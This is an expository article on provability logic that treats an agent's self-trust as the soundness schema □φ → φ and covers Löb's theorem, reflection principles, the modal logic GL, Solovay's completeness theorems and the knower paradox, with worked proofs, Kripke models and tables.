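# Soundness as a modal operator: how a formal agent can state, test and affirm that its own beliefs are sound

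## What it means for an agent to assert its own soundness

In mathematical logic, a theory is sound if everything it proves is true. A formal agent is an idealised reasoner that believes exactly what some fixed theory proves, so its beliefs are sound when the theory is. Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931 that a theory containing ordinary arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. An agent with such a theory can therefore state that its own beliefs are true, though proving this is much harder. Logicians write the claim one sentence at a time, as □φ → φ, which means that if the agent believes φ, then φ.

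Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine M that reasons in a fixed theory and may perform a certain action only after proving a sentence A. To save effort, M builds an assistant with the same axioms and rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M still may not act, because the report establishes only that A is provable, and the step from there to A is the soundness claim □A → A. By Löb's theorem (1955), M can prove that claim only if it can prove A anyway. M therefore has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. Weaver adapted the case from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a study of AI systems that must approve the construction of successors much like themselves.

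### The agent and its theory

Let T be the agent's theory, which consists of a set of axioms and the rules of first-order logic. A computer must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom. T contains Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists seven basic axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, such as x + 0 = x, to which PA adds induction. Induction is the principle that, for every formula φ(x), if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of all numbers. This gives infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but a computer can easily check whether a sentence is one of them.

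The agent believes φ when T proves φ, meaning that there is a finite sequence of formulas that starts from the axioms, follows the rules and ends in φ. This definition is exact but heavily idealised, because the agent believes every consequence of its axioms, including those whose shortest proof would not fit in any physical memory.

### How arithmetic expresses belief

The language of arithmetic has names only for numbers, so Gödel gave every formula a number. Suppose the symbol 0 has number 1, the symbol = has number 2 and the negation sign ¬ has number 3. A string of symbols is coded by raising successive primes to the numbers of its symbols and multiplying the results. Then 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and its negation ¬0 = 0 has the code 2³ × 3¹ × 5² × 7¹ = 4,200. Negating a formula now corresponds to an arithmetical function that takes 90 to 4,200. Any other scheme works if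 a machine can convert formulas to codes and back. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the numeral that names the code of φ.

Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they have codes too. A machine can check whether a given sequence is a proof of a given formula, and T can reproduce every such check. There is a formula Prf(y, x) that T proves of a pair of numbers when y codes a proof of the formula with code x, and refutes otherwise. The provability predicate is then

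Prov(x): ∃y Prf(y, x).

Under the toy coding, "the agent believes that 0 = 0" is the sentence Prov(90). The box □φ abbreviates Prov(⌜φ⌝). The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes this shorthand as a little misleading, because □φ contains the numeral for φ's code rather than φ itself.

A calculation can confirm Prov(φ) when φ has a proof, but no calculation can refute it when φ has none, because the search through possible proofs never ends.

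The main theorems about □ rest on three properties, the derivability conditions, which Hilbert and Bernays first formulated in 1939 and Löb later simplified:

- **D1 (necessitation).** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. For example, T proves 1 + 1 = 2; that proof has some code n, and T verifies by calculation that n codes a proof of 1 + 1 = 2.
- **D2 (distribution).** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). For example, a proof of "if 9 is odd, 81 is odd" followed by a proof of "9 is odd" needs only one more line to become a proof of "81 is odd", and T proves that this recipe always works.
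- **D3 (positive introspection).** T proves □φ → □□φ. For example, T proves that if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof in T, then T proves that it has one, and T need not know whether the proof exists.

Some authors swap the numbers of D2 and D3. It is also easy to confuse D1, a rule about what T proves, with D3, an implication that T itself proves. Establishing D3 for PA means carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

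None of the three conditions requires the agent's beliefs to be true. An exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows this with the formula "x is the code of a sentence". If this formula replaces Prov(x), the agent "believes" every sentence and its negation, yet D1, D2 and D3 all hold.

Conditions D1 to D3 exclude some formulas that are true of exactly the theorems of T. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant of provability that holds of a sentence if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code. If T is consistent, Rosser's predicate holds of just the theorems of T. But T can prove that the predicate does not hold of 0 = 1, which looks like a proof that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove this for any predicate that satisfies D1 to D3, so Rosser's predicate must break at least one of them. T can therefore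 prove different things about two formulas that are true of the same sentences, and a claim of self-trust has to specify which formula it uses.

The diagonal lemma supplies self-reference. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that

T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

If A(x) is "x is even", for instance, D is true exactly when D's own code is even. The construction uses a function diag, which takes the code of a formula B(x) and returns the code of B(⌜B⌝), the sentence formed by substituting the numeral for B's own code for x. This function is computable, so T can express it. Now let B(x) be "A holds of diag(x)", and let D be B(⌜B⌝). Then D is "A holds of diag(⌜B⌝)", and diag(⌜B⌝) is the code of D. The lemma guarantees only that T proves D and A(⌜D⌝) equivalent. They need not mean the same thing, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "D says of itself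 that it has property A" as a useful but misleading figure of speech.

### Soundness is more than consistency

The standard numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, each a finite number of steps from zero. T is sound if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true of the standard numbers. T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, or equivalently, if it does not prove 0 = 1. Soundness implies consistency, since 0 = 1 is false.

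A consistent theory need not be sound. Assume that PA is consistent, and let PA* be PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". Then PA* is also consistent. If it proved a contradiction, PA would refute the extra axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. But PA* is unsound, because its extra axiom states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and no standard number does. This false axiom does not lead to a contradiction because it does not specify which number codes the proof. For each numeral, PA* proves that it does not code such a proof, while also proving that some number does.

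An agent that reasons in PA* is wrong about its own beliefs. Every proof in PA is also a proof in PA*, so PA* proves its own inconsistency, □(0 = 1). It also proves that 0 = 1 is false. Together these refute □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. The agent wrongly believes that it believes 0 = 1, so it rejects its own soundness. Its beliefs are consistent, so testing them for contradictions would not expose the mistake.

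There are grades between the two properties. Łełyk and Walsh call a theory Γ-sound when all its theorems in a class Γ of sentences are true (*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, 2025). PA* fails at a very low grade, often called 1-consistency, which requires only that a theory prove no false sentence of the form "there is a number such that...", where a computer can check whether any given number meets the condition.

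### Three reflection principles

A reflection principle is a formal statement that a theory is sound. Logicians use three main versions.

**Local reflection** consists of one axiom for each sentence φ:

□φ → φ.

Let Sound(φ) denote this conditional, □φ → φ. Consistency is the instance where φ is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the conditional □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1). The other instances extend the same assurance to sentences that are not obviously false.

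**Uniform reflection** allows φ to contain a variable, and has one axiom for each formula φ(x):

∀x (□φ(ẋ) → φ(x)).

The dot means that the numeral for x stands inside the coded formula, so □φ(ẋ) covers φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. The advantage of uniform over local reflection appears when T can prove that all of these instances are provable. Let φ(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". Weaver recounts a short argument, which can be carried out in T, that each instance is provable. Either x is not such a proof, and a finite calculation confirms this, or x is such a proof, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. So T proves ∀x □φ(ẋ). Uniform reflection then gives ∀x φ(x), which states that T is consistent. Local reflection applied to the same instances yields φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on separately, but no finite proof can include them all.

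In this example, local reflection can also reach the conclusion, through Sound(0 = 1). In general it cannot, since uniform reflection is properly stronger than local reflection, as Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*.

**Global reflection** is a single sentence, in which x ranges over the codes of sentences of T:

∀x (Prov(x) → True(x)).

The local and uniform versions are infinite lists, so an agent could believe every item on one without believing the single statement that all its beliefs are true. *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) reports that Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy, who studied these principles in the 1960s, took the global version to be the intended claim of soundness.

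Global reflection needs a truth predicate because it generalises over all sentences. In □φ → φ, the part before the arrow contains a numeral for φ's code, which the box notation hides, and the part after it is φ itself. To generalise, one replaces the numeral with a variable x. But x cannot stand alone after the arrow, because it stands for a number, and a number is neither true nor false. The predicate True(x) turns the code back into a claim. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in T's own language can do this for every sentence of that language.

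Arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, where complexity depends on how many times "for all" and "there is" alternate. Łełyk and Walsh use these partial truth predicates to write soundness for each such class as one sentence:

∀φ ∈ Γ (Prov(φ) → True_Γ(φ)).

However, each of these sentences covers only its own level of complexity, not the whole language. To assert soundness for the whole language, the agent needs a new symbol, True, and axioms for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) points out that the global reflection principle is empty without such axioms. If True could hold of every sentence, even an inconsistent theory would satisfy the principle. With quite minimal axioms for True, global reflection implies every instance of uniform reflection, which implies every instance of local reflection.

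### Being sound, and proving it

Three claims sound alike in English: that T is sound, that someone outside T asserts its soundness, and that T proves its own soundness. PA is sound, and we can assert this from outside PA, but PA cannot prove it.

All of PA's theorems are true of the standard numbers, so every instance of Sound(φ) for PA is also true. If PA does not prove φ, the conditional holds trivially, and if PA does prove φ, then φ is true. A mathematician can assert and prove this in a richer theory, such as PA with suitable axioms for truth, where the global principle for PA is a theorem. PA itself proves Sound(φ) only when it already proves φ, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the trivial case. The conditional then follows from φ alone.

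A proof of soundness within T is no evidence of soundness either, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including all the instances of Sound(φ). Assuming that PA is sound, the possibilities look like this:

| Agent's theory | Consistent | Sound | Proves Sound(φ) for every φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | yes | yes | no |
| PA + "PA is inconsistent" | yes | no | no; it refutes Sound(0 = 1) |
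| PA + "0 = 1" | no | no | yes |

The second incompleteness theorem rules out a row with "yes" in every column for any computable set of axioms that contains PA.

*The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) observes that anyone who commits to the axioms of a theory such as PA seems bound to commit to reflection over it too, yet reflection does not follow from those axioms. Gödel argued similarly in a 1951 lecture that a person who perceives with certainty that some axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and so has a mathematical insight that does not follow from the axioms. Weaver's machine lacks that insight. It accepts every axiom its assistant used and would accept every line of the assistant's proof, but it has no general principle that would let it accept the result without reading the proof.

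## Writing soundness with a modal operator

The claim □φ → φ contains only an arrow, a box and a sentence, so most questions about it can be answered without examining the underlying arithmetic. Modal logic, the logic of expressions such as "necessarily" and "it is known that", provides a language that leaves out this arithmetic. Its formulas are built from variables (p, q, r, ...), a symbol ⊥ for contradiction, the arrow → and the operator □. The other connectives are abbreviations, such as ¬φ for φ → ⊥.

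A realization f translates these formulas into arithmetic. It assigns an arithmetical sentence to each variable and then follows three rules:

- f(⊥) is 0 = 1.
- f(φ → ψ) is f(φ) → f(ψ).
- f(□φ) is Prov(⌜f(φ)⌝).

If f(p) is Goldbach's conjecture, then □p → p becomes "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture holds". If f(p) is 1 + 1 = 2, the same formula becomes a trivial claim, which T proves. A modal formula is therefore a pattern with many arithmetical instances, and the useful question is whether T proves all of them.

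### The logic GL

GL, named after Gödel and Löb, has all propositional tautologies as axioms, together with every formula of these two forms:

- **K:** □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
- **Löb:** □(□φ → φ) → □φ

Its rules are modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) and necessitation (from a theorem φ, infer □φ). Necessitation is condition D1 and K is condition D2. The Löb axiom is Löb's theorem written as a formula: if the agent believes it is right about φ, it believes φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom first appeared in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics; the paper did not discuss arithmetic.

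Positive introspection, condition D3, is missing from the list because it follows from the rest. Let ψ be the formula φ ∧ □φ.

1. φ → (□ψ → ψ). Suppose φ and □ψ. Since φ is part of ψ, □ψ gives □φ, and φ together with □φ is ψ.
2. □φ → □(□ψ → ψ), from line 1 by necessitation and K.
3. □φ → □ψ, from line 2 by the Löb axiom.
4. □φ → □□φ, because □φ is also part of ψ.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, call this derivation "a tedious puzzle" and add line 4 as an axiom instead. They translate the main theorems about GL into Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

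### An agent in three worlds

A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that determines which worlds each world "sees", and a truth value for each variable at each world. The formula □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world it sees. In a model of the agent's beliefs, a world w sees exactly the worlds compatible with everything the agent believes at w.

GL holds in models where the relation between worlds is transitive and no path through the worlds goes on forever. Transitivity means that if one world is related to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is related to the third. In a finite transitive model, ruling out endless paths just means that no world is related to itself. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite model of this kind. We can therefore show that GL does not prove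 a formula by finding one such model, often a small one, in which the formula fails. A computer can also decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL.

Consider three worlds in a chain. World a sees b and c, world b sees c, and world c sees nothing.

| Formula | Meaning | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬□⊥ | the agent is consistent | true | true | false |
| □¬□⊥ | the agent believes it is consistent | false | false | true |
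| □□⊥ | the agent believes it believes a contradiction | false | true | true |

Since c sees no worlds, every formula that begins with □ is true there, so at c the agent believes everything, including ⊥ and its own consistency. At a and b the agent is consistent but cannot believe that it is, because both worlds see c, where it is inconsistent. In every finite model of GL, the agent believes in its own consistency only at dead ends, where it believes everything, because every other world sees a dead end. GL therefore proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which is the second incompleteness theorem in modal form.

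The agent is also wrong about something at each of the three worlds. At c it believes ⊥. At b it believes □⊥, which is false because it does not believe ⊥ there. At a it believes □□⊥, which the table shows to be false at a. The agent has a false belief at every world of every finite model of GL. If the longest path from a world has n steps, the agent at that world falsely believes □ⁿ⊥, meaning ⊥ with n boxes in front.

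### What the agent proves and what is true of it

Robert Solovay proved two theorems in 1976 that connect these models to arithmetic. His first theorem concerns any T that is 1-consistent:

GL proves φ if and only if T proves f(φ) for every realization f.

The left-to-right direction follows from D1, D2 and the fact that T proves Löb's theorem about itself. For the converse, suppose GL does not prove φ. Then φ fails at the root of some finite tree of worlds. Solovay defined a computable function that climbs this tree and moves to a new world only when it finds a proof in T that it will not stay there. The definition refers to proofs about the function itself, so Solovay needed the diagonal lemma. Sentences of the form "the function ends up at world w" then reproduce the tree within arithmetic and give a realization that turns φ into a sentence T cannot prove. *Solovay's completeness without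 fixed points* (2017) later proved the same result without using self-reference to define the sentences.

The soundness formula □p → p fails at a world where p is false and from which no world is accessible, so GL does not prove it. By the theorem, there is then an arithmetical sentence φ for which T does not prove Sound(φ). The logic is the same for every 1-consistent T, so a modal argument about self-trust covers all such agents. Artemov (2007), in *On Two Models of Provability*, reports a stronger version with one realization f for all modal formulas, under which PA proves f(A) only when GL proves A.

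Solovay's second theorem describes what is true of the agent, whether or not the agent can prove it. Let S be the system whose axioms are the theorems of GL and every formula □φ → φ, and whose only rule is modus ponens. If T is sound, then

S proves φ if and only if f(φ) is true for every realization f.

S has no necessitation rule, and adding one would make it inconsistent:

1. □⊥ → ⊥, an axiom of S.
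2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), by necessitation.
3. □⊥, by the Löb axiom.
4. ⊥, from lines 1 and 3.

Without necessitation, line 2 is only an assumption, and the contradiction refutes it. S therefore proves both Sound(⊥) and ¬□Sound(⊥), which mean that the agent is consistent but does not believe that it is.

S is no harder to handle than GL. Saitou and Noguchi show that S proves φ exactly when GL derives φ from finitely many instances of soundness, one for each formula that appears under a box in φ. They also verified in Lean a theorem of Lev Beklemishev that covers unsound agents. It gives the modal truths about T for every possible degree of soundness:

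| Agent's theory T | Modal truths about T: GL plus |
|---|---|
| sound | Sound(φ) for every φ |
| 1-consistent but unsound | Sound(⊥), and Sound(□φ ∨ □ψ) for every φ and ψ |
| not 1-consistent, and proves no □ⁿ⊥ | Sound(⊥), Sound(□⊥), Sound(□□⊥) and so on |
| proves □ⁿ⊥, with n as small as possible | ¬Sound(□ⁿ⊥) |

As in S, the only rule for these additions is modus ponens. The theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" falls in the last row with n = 1. It proves □⊥ but is consistent, so we must add to GL the statement that the agent wrongly believes □⊥. A theory in the second row makes mistakes, but never about whether it believes at least one of two given sentences.

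### The operator Sound

The schema □φ → φ stands for infinitely many formulas, one for each φ. Sound(φ) abbreviates □φ → φ, so treating it as an operator adds nothing to what the language can express, but it makes it easier to ask which laws self-trust obeys. *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance* (Fan, 2024) studies the operator Wφ, which means that the agent believes φ but φ is false. Since Wφ is equivalent to ¬Sound(φ), every law for W can be rewritten as a law for Sound.

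Sound(φ) is false when the agent believes φ and φ is false, and true otherwise. Because ⊥ is always false, Sound(⊥) is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the agent's consistency.

Sound is closed under conjunction, which means that

Sound(φ) ∧ Sound(ψ) → Sound(φ ∧ ψ).

If the agent is sound about φ and about ψ, meaning that it believes each only if it is true, then it is sound about φ ∧ ψ. An agent that believes φ ∧ ψ believes both φ and ψ, so both are true, and so is φ ∧ ψ. The converse fails, and soundness does not distribute over implication. A model with two worlds, b and c, is a counterexample to both principles. Only c is accessible from b, p is true only at c, and q is false at both worlds. At b the agent believes p, which is false, and does not believe q. It is therefore sound about q, p ∧ q and q → p, but not about p.

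- Sound(p ∧ q) is true at b, because the agent does not believe p ∧ q. Sound(p) is false there, so being right about a conjunction does not imply being right about each part.
- Sound(q → p) is true at b, because q → p is true there. Sound(q) is true as well, because the agent does not believe q. Yet Sound(p) is false, so Sound(q → p) and Sound(q) do not together imply Sound(p).

In both cases, Sound holds of a sentence only because the agent does not believe it. Someone who has checked that an agent is sound on q and on q → p has therefore learned nothing about p unless the agent believes both sentences. If it does, both are true, and so p is true.

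Two weaker laws still hold, and both come from Fan's axioms. An agent that is right about φ ∧ ψ is right about at least one of φ and ψ, because if it falsely believed both, it would also falsely believe their conjunction. If φ provably implies a false sentence ψ, an agent that is right about ψ is also right about φ. Being right about a false sentence means not believing it, and believing φ would commit the agent to ψ, so the agent cannot believe φ.

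Applying Sound twice gives nothing new:

Sound(Sound(φ)) ↔ Sound(φ).

Suppose the agent is wrong about φ. It believes φ, so it also believes the weaker claim Sound(φ). That claim is false, so the agent is wrong about it too. This proves the implication from left to right, and the other direction holds because Sound applies to every truth. *Notes on neighborhood semantics for logics of unknown truths and false beliefs* (2020) derives the left-to-right half in the notation of W and applies it to conversation, where if you have a false belief about p and someone tells you "you are wrong about p", you still have the false belief.

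So far these laws have not used the Löb axiom. With it, GL also proves

□Sound(φ) ↔ □φ.

The agent believes it is right about φ exactly when it already believes φ. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, an essay on cooperation between agents that reason by proof, calls □φ → φ "reliability" and belief in it "trust". One commenter objected to the word "reliability" because, if the agent can bring φ about, □φ → φ may be true because the agent acts on its belief and makes φ true. If φ were a bad outcome, the commenter would call this disposition "harmful fatalism". The objection matters for agents that choose actions, but not for arithmetical sentences, whose truth does not depend on what anyone does.

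Sound cannot fully replace □. Fan proves this with two models in which every world sees itself, so that no belief is ever false. One has a single world, where p is true. The other has two worlds that see each other, with p true at one and false at the other. The agent believes p in the first model but not in the second. W is always false in both, so no formula written with W alone can tell the single world from the p-world of the pair. GL does not allow worlds that see themselves, and Fan has another result that applies there:

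Wψ → (□φ ↔ W(φ ∧ ψ)).

Given one sentence ψ that the agent is wrong about, W is enough to recover all its beliefs. Every world of a finite GL model has such a sentence, □ⁿ⊥, where n depends on the world.

### Soundness in one sentence

A quantifier over propositions would turn the whole schema into one formula:

∀p (□p → p).

The variable p now ranges over all arithmetical sentences, and the formula is true exactly when T is sound. Logicians have studied provability logic with quantifiers of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example ∀p ∀q ∃r □((□p ∨ □q) ↔ □r), which means that for any two sentences there is a third that T proves if and only if T proves at least one of the first two. PA proves this principle.

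GL and S are decidable, but Vladimir Shavrukov showed that no algorithm can decide which formulas are valid once propositional quantifiers are added. In Artemov's sharper statement of the result, the theory of PA's sentences under the logical connectives and provability is as strong as the set of all arithmetical truths.

Quantifying also makes it harder for the agent to believe the claim. Translating □∀p (□p → p) into arithmetic requires turning the part after the box into a single sentence with a code. That sentence is the global reflection principle, which requires a truth predicate, so an agent must have one to hold a single belief covering all its beliefs. An agent that only has to affirm soundness for particular sentences can use Sound.

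### Building truth into the operator

Gödel's 1933 modal treatment of provability included soundness as an axiom. He wrote Bφ for "φ is provable". With □ in place of B, his axioms were the tautologies, K, □φ → □□φ and □φ → φ, and necessitation was a rule. This is the modal logic S4. He wanted to interpret intuitionistic logic, in which a statement counts as true only if it has a proof. The soundness axiom □φ → φ suits an informal notion of provability, in which a proof is any argument that establishes its conclusion.

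S4 does not describe provability in a fixed theory T. Necessitation turns the axiom □⊥ → ⊥ into □(□⊥ → ⊥), which under the arithmetical translation means that T proves its own consistency. Gödel noticed that this conflicts with his second incompleteness theorem. According to Artemov, Gödel's 1933 paper left S4 as a provability calculus without a provability semantics, and left Prov, which had a semantics, without a calculus. GL provided the calculus for Prov. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) addresses the missing semantics for S4 by letting the boxes refer to a hierarchy of sound theories instead of one theory.

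In a 1938 lecture, Gödel suggested another solution, replacing "φ has a proof" with "t is a proof of φ" for a specific t. PA proves "if t is a proof of φ, then φ" for each t, because if t is a proof of φ, PA can prove φ by the same steps, and if it isn't, PA can prove by calculation that it isn't. Artemov developed the idea into the Logic of Proofs and showed that replacing each named proof in its theorems with a box gives exactly the theorems of S4.

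There is also a way to get the S4 laws without naming proofs. Define a new operator by

⊡φ = φ ∧ □φ,

which means that φ is true and the agent believes it. Now ⊡φ → φ is a tautology, and the agent can prove it without trusting itself at all. The other S4 laws follow from GL. Robert Goldblatt and George Boolos showed that the exact logic of "true and provable" is S4 with one more axiom, due to Andrzej Grzegorczyk:

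⊡(⊡(φ → ⊡φ) → φ) → φ.

This logic is called Grz. *Grzegorczyk Logic Unlocked* (2025) explains the axiom by treating a sentence's truth value as something that can change from world to world. If the value can still change, then some accessible world gives the sentence its penultimate value, meaning that the value can change only once more. S4 also permits two mutually accessible worlds with p true at one and false at the other, so that p can alternate forever. Grz rules this out, and its finite models are partial orders, in which two different worlds are never mutually accessible.

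Unlike □, ⊡ does not express what the agent proves. At world c in the three-world chain, the agent believes ⊥, so □⊥ is true, but ⊡⊥ is false because ⊥ is false. ⊡φ is false for every mistaken belief φ, so a formula written only with ⊡ cannot express that the agent has a mistaken belief. Replacing every □ in a formula with ⊡ also removes the contrast in Solovay's theorems, because GL proves the resulting formula exactly when S does. When T is sound, the agent therefore proves every general truth about "true and provable", including ⊡φ → φ, but it gains no grounds for trusting its own proofs. When Weaver's machine receives its assistant's report, it learns □A. To get ⊡A, it would have to establish A separately, and then it would no longer need the report. ⊡ is useful for describing knowledge, which has to be true, but Sound is better for asking whether an agent may rely on what it has proved.

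### Operators and predicates

In the modal language, □ is an operator that attaches directly to a formula, as ¬ does, so □φ contains φ itself. In arithmetic, Prov is a predicate and applies only to φ's code. Modal logicians usually treat necessity as an operator too. In *A new modal liar*, Parent (2016) traces this preference mainly to Richard Montague's argument that treating necessity as a predicate that obeys □φ → φ leads to a paradox like the liar ("this sentence is false"). Parent thinks the preference is exaggerated and argues that a similar paradox arises for operators.

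The difference between a predicate and an operator matters because the diagonal lemma provides self-referential sentences for a predicate in the language of arithmetic. An operator applies to sentences rather than to their codes, so one generally has to assume that there is a sentence D equivalent to ¬□D. In their Lean proofs of the incompleteness theorems, Saitou and Noguchi had to assume separately that the theory has such sentences, because the derivability conditions alone were not enough.

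A modal logic of soundness can therefore be consistent even though no agent that knows arithmetic could adopt it. S4, for example, is consistent because all its theorems hold in a model with a single world that is accessible from itself. In that model □φ and φ always have the same truth value, so no sentence D is equivalent to ¬□D. If the box is a predicate in a theory that contains arithmetic, the diagonal lemma produces such a D, and the S4 laws lead to a contradiction. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) says that systems with full necessitation for a predicate "blow up extremely easily".

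GL avoids this problem because its □ already stands for a predicate. It also has many self-referential sentences without needing to assume them. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved that if p occurs only under boxes in a formula F(p), then GL proves H ↔ F(H) for some formula H without p, and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. When F(p) is ¬□p, H is ¬□⊥, so a sentence meaning "the agent does not believe this sentence" is equivalent to the claim that the agent is consistent.

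## Testing the statement with self-referential sentences

Self-referential sentences show that believing □φ → φ commits an agent to more than it seems to, even though the formula means only that φ is true if the agent believes it. Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H, so that H amounts to "T proves this sentence". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that it does. His argument uses only half of the equivalence, □H → H, and works for any sentence in place of H.

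### Löb's theorem line by line

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. For the proof, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ such that T proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

In words, ψ amounts to "if the agent believes this sentence, then φ". Each line below is a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | fixed point, left to right |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | necessitation, line 1 |
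| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | distribution, line 2 |
| 4 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | distribution |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | positive introspection |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption of soundness about φ |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | fixed point, right to left, line 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | necessitation, line 10 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

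Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ, whether or not the agent trusts itself. Only line 8 assumes self-trust, and four lines later the agent has proved φ without any evidence for it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists four conditions that the proof needs: distribution, positive introspection, necessitation and the sentence ψ. It notes that logicians sometimes leave ψ off the list because arithmetic always supplies it. Payor's lemma, which is related to Löb's theorem and helps agents cooperate, needs neither ψ nor positive introspection.

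The agent can carry out this reasoning itself. By line 7, T proves that □φ → φ implies □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. Necessitation and distribution turn (□φ → φ) → ψ into □(□φ → φ) → □ψ, and line 7 then gives

□(□φ → φ) → □φ,

the characteristic axiom of GL. The converse is easy. Since φ → (□φ → φ) is a tautology, an agent that believes φ also believes □φ → φ. Together the two directions give □Sound(φ) ↔ □φ, so the agent trusts itself about φ only if it already believes φ.

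Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives an everyday case in which this seems wrong. People are rarely mistaken about whether they have an elder brother, so someone may sensibly think "if I believe I have an elder brother, then I have an elder brother" without thinking that he has one. But an agent that satisfies D1 to D3 and believes this conditional must also believe that it has an elder brother, even if it is an only child.

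Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The assumption □⊥ → ⊥ is then the claim that T is consistent, and if T proves this, it also proves ⊥. The sentence ψ becomes equivalent to ¬□ψ, so it is Gödel's sentence, "the agent does not believe this sentence".

A consistent agent cannot prove that it does not believe a given sentence. For example, it cannot prove that it does not believe 0 = 1, even if it never comes to believe this. If T proved ¬□φ, it would also prove □φ → φ, because a conditional with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem T would then prove φ, and by necessitation □φ, which contradicts ¬□φ. Perlis draws the same conclusion for any belief predicate that satisfies the three conditions.

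### What the self-referential sentence means

The sentence ψ looks like a trick invented for the proof. In GL, however, it has a plain meaning. Consider the equation

p ↔ (□p → q),

where p amounts to "if the agent believes this sentence, then q". To show that □q → q solves it, substitute Sound(q) for p on the right-hand side, which gives □Sound(q) → q. The agent believes Sound(q) exactly when it believes q, so this is equivalent to □q → q, which is Sound(q) again.

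De Jongh and Sambin's uniqueness result then implies that every solution is provably equivalent to Sound(q). The ψ in Löb's proof is therefore equivalent to the soundness claim for φ, and T proves this equivalence, ψ ↔ (□φ → φ). An agent that says "if I believe this sentence, then q" is in effect claiming that if it believes q, then q is true, and it can prove this claim only if it can prove q.

The three-world chain from the discussion of GL illustrates why the equation has exactly one solution. World a sees b and c, b sees c, and c sees nothing. Let q be true only at c.

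| World | q | □p | p, computed as □p → q | Sound(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | true | true, since c sees nothing | true | true |
| b | false | true, since p is true at c | false | false |
| a | false | false, since p is false at b | true | true |

The value of p at a world depends on q there and on the value of p at worlds farther along the chain, so we can work it out backwards from c. This method fails if a world sees itself, because the value of p there may depend on itself.

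### The knower paradox

In models of knowledge, every world is normally accessible from itself. Whatever an agent knows is true (factivity, Kφ → φ), so the actual world is always compatible with its knowledge. Factivity is the soundness schema with K in place of □.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the knower paradox in 1960. Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* describes it as a purified form of the surprise examination paradox, in which a teacher announces a test on a day that the students will not know in advance. The purified version needs only a sentence λ that amounts to "the agent does not know this sentence". The shortest argument comes from Montague's 1963 theorem, which assumes that K is a predicate in a theory containing arithmetic, that Kφ → φ is an axiom for every sentence φ, and that the agent knows every theorem.

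1. λ ↔ ¬Kλ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Kλ → λ, by factivity.
3. Kλ → ¬Kλ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬Kλ, from line 3, because a sentence that implies its own negation is false.
5. λ, from lines 1 and 4.
6. Kλ, by necessitation from line 5.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Factivity and necessitation are enough to derive the contradiction. The argument uses neither positive introspection nor distribution, so an agent cannot avoid the contradiction by knowing less about its own knowledge or by failing to draw conclusions from what it knows.

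Tarski's theorem on truth uses the same sentence. In *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, Bolander (2003) proves a version with the axiom Kφ ↔ φ, which would make the agent's knowledge both correct and complete. No one expects an agent to know every truth, so losing that axiom worried few researchers in artificial intelligence. Montague kept the requirement that whatever the agent knows is true, but replaced "the agent knows every truth" with "the agent knows every theorem", which is a much more reasonable thing to want. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* therefore treats the results about knowledge and necessity as generalisations of Tarski's.

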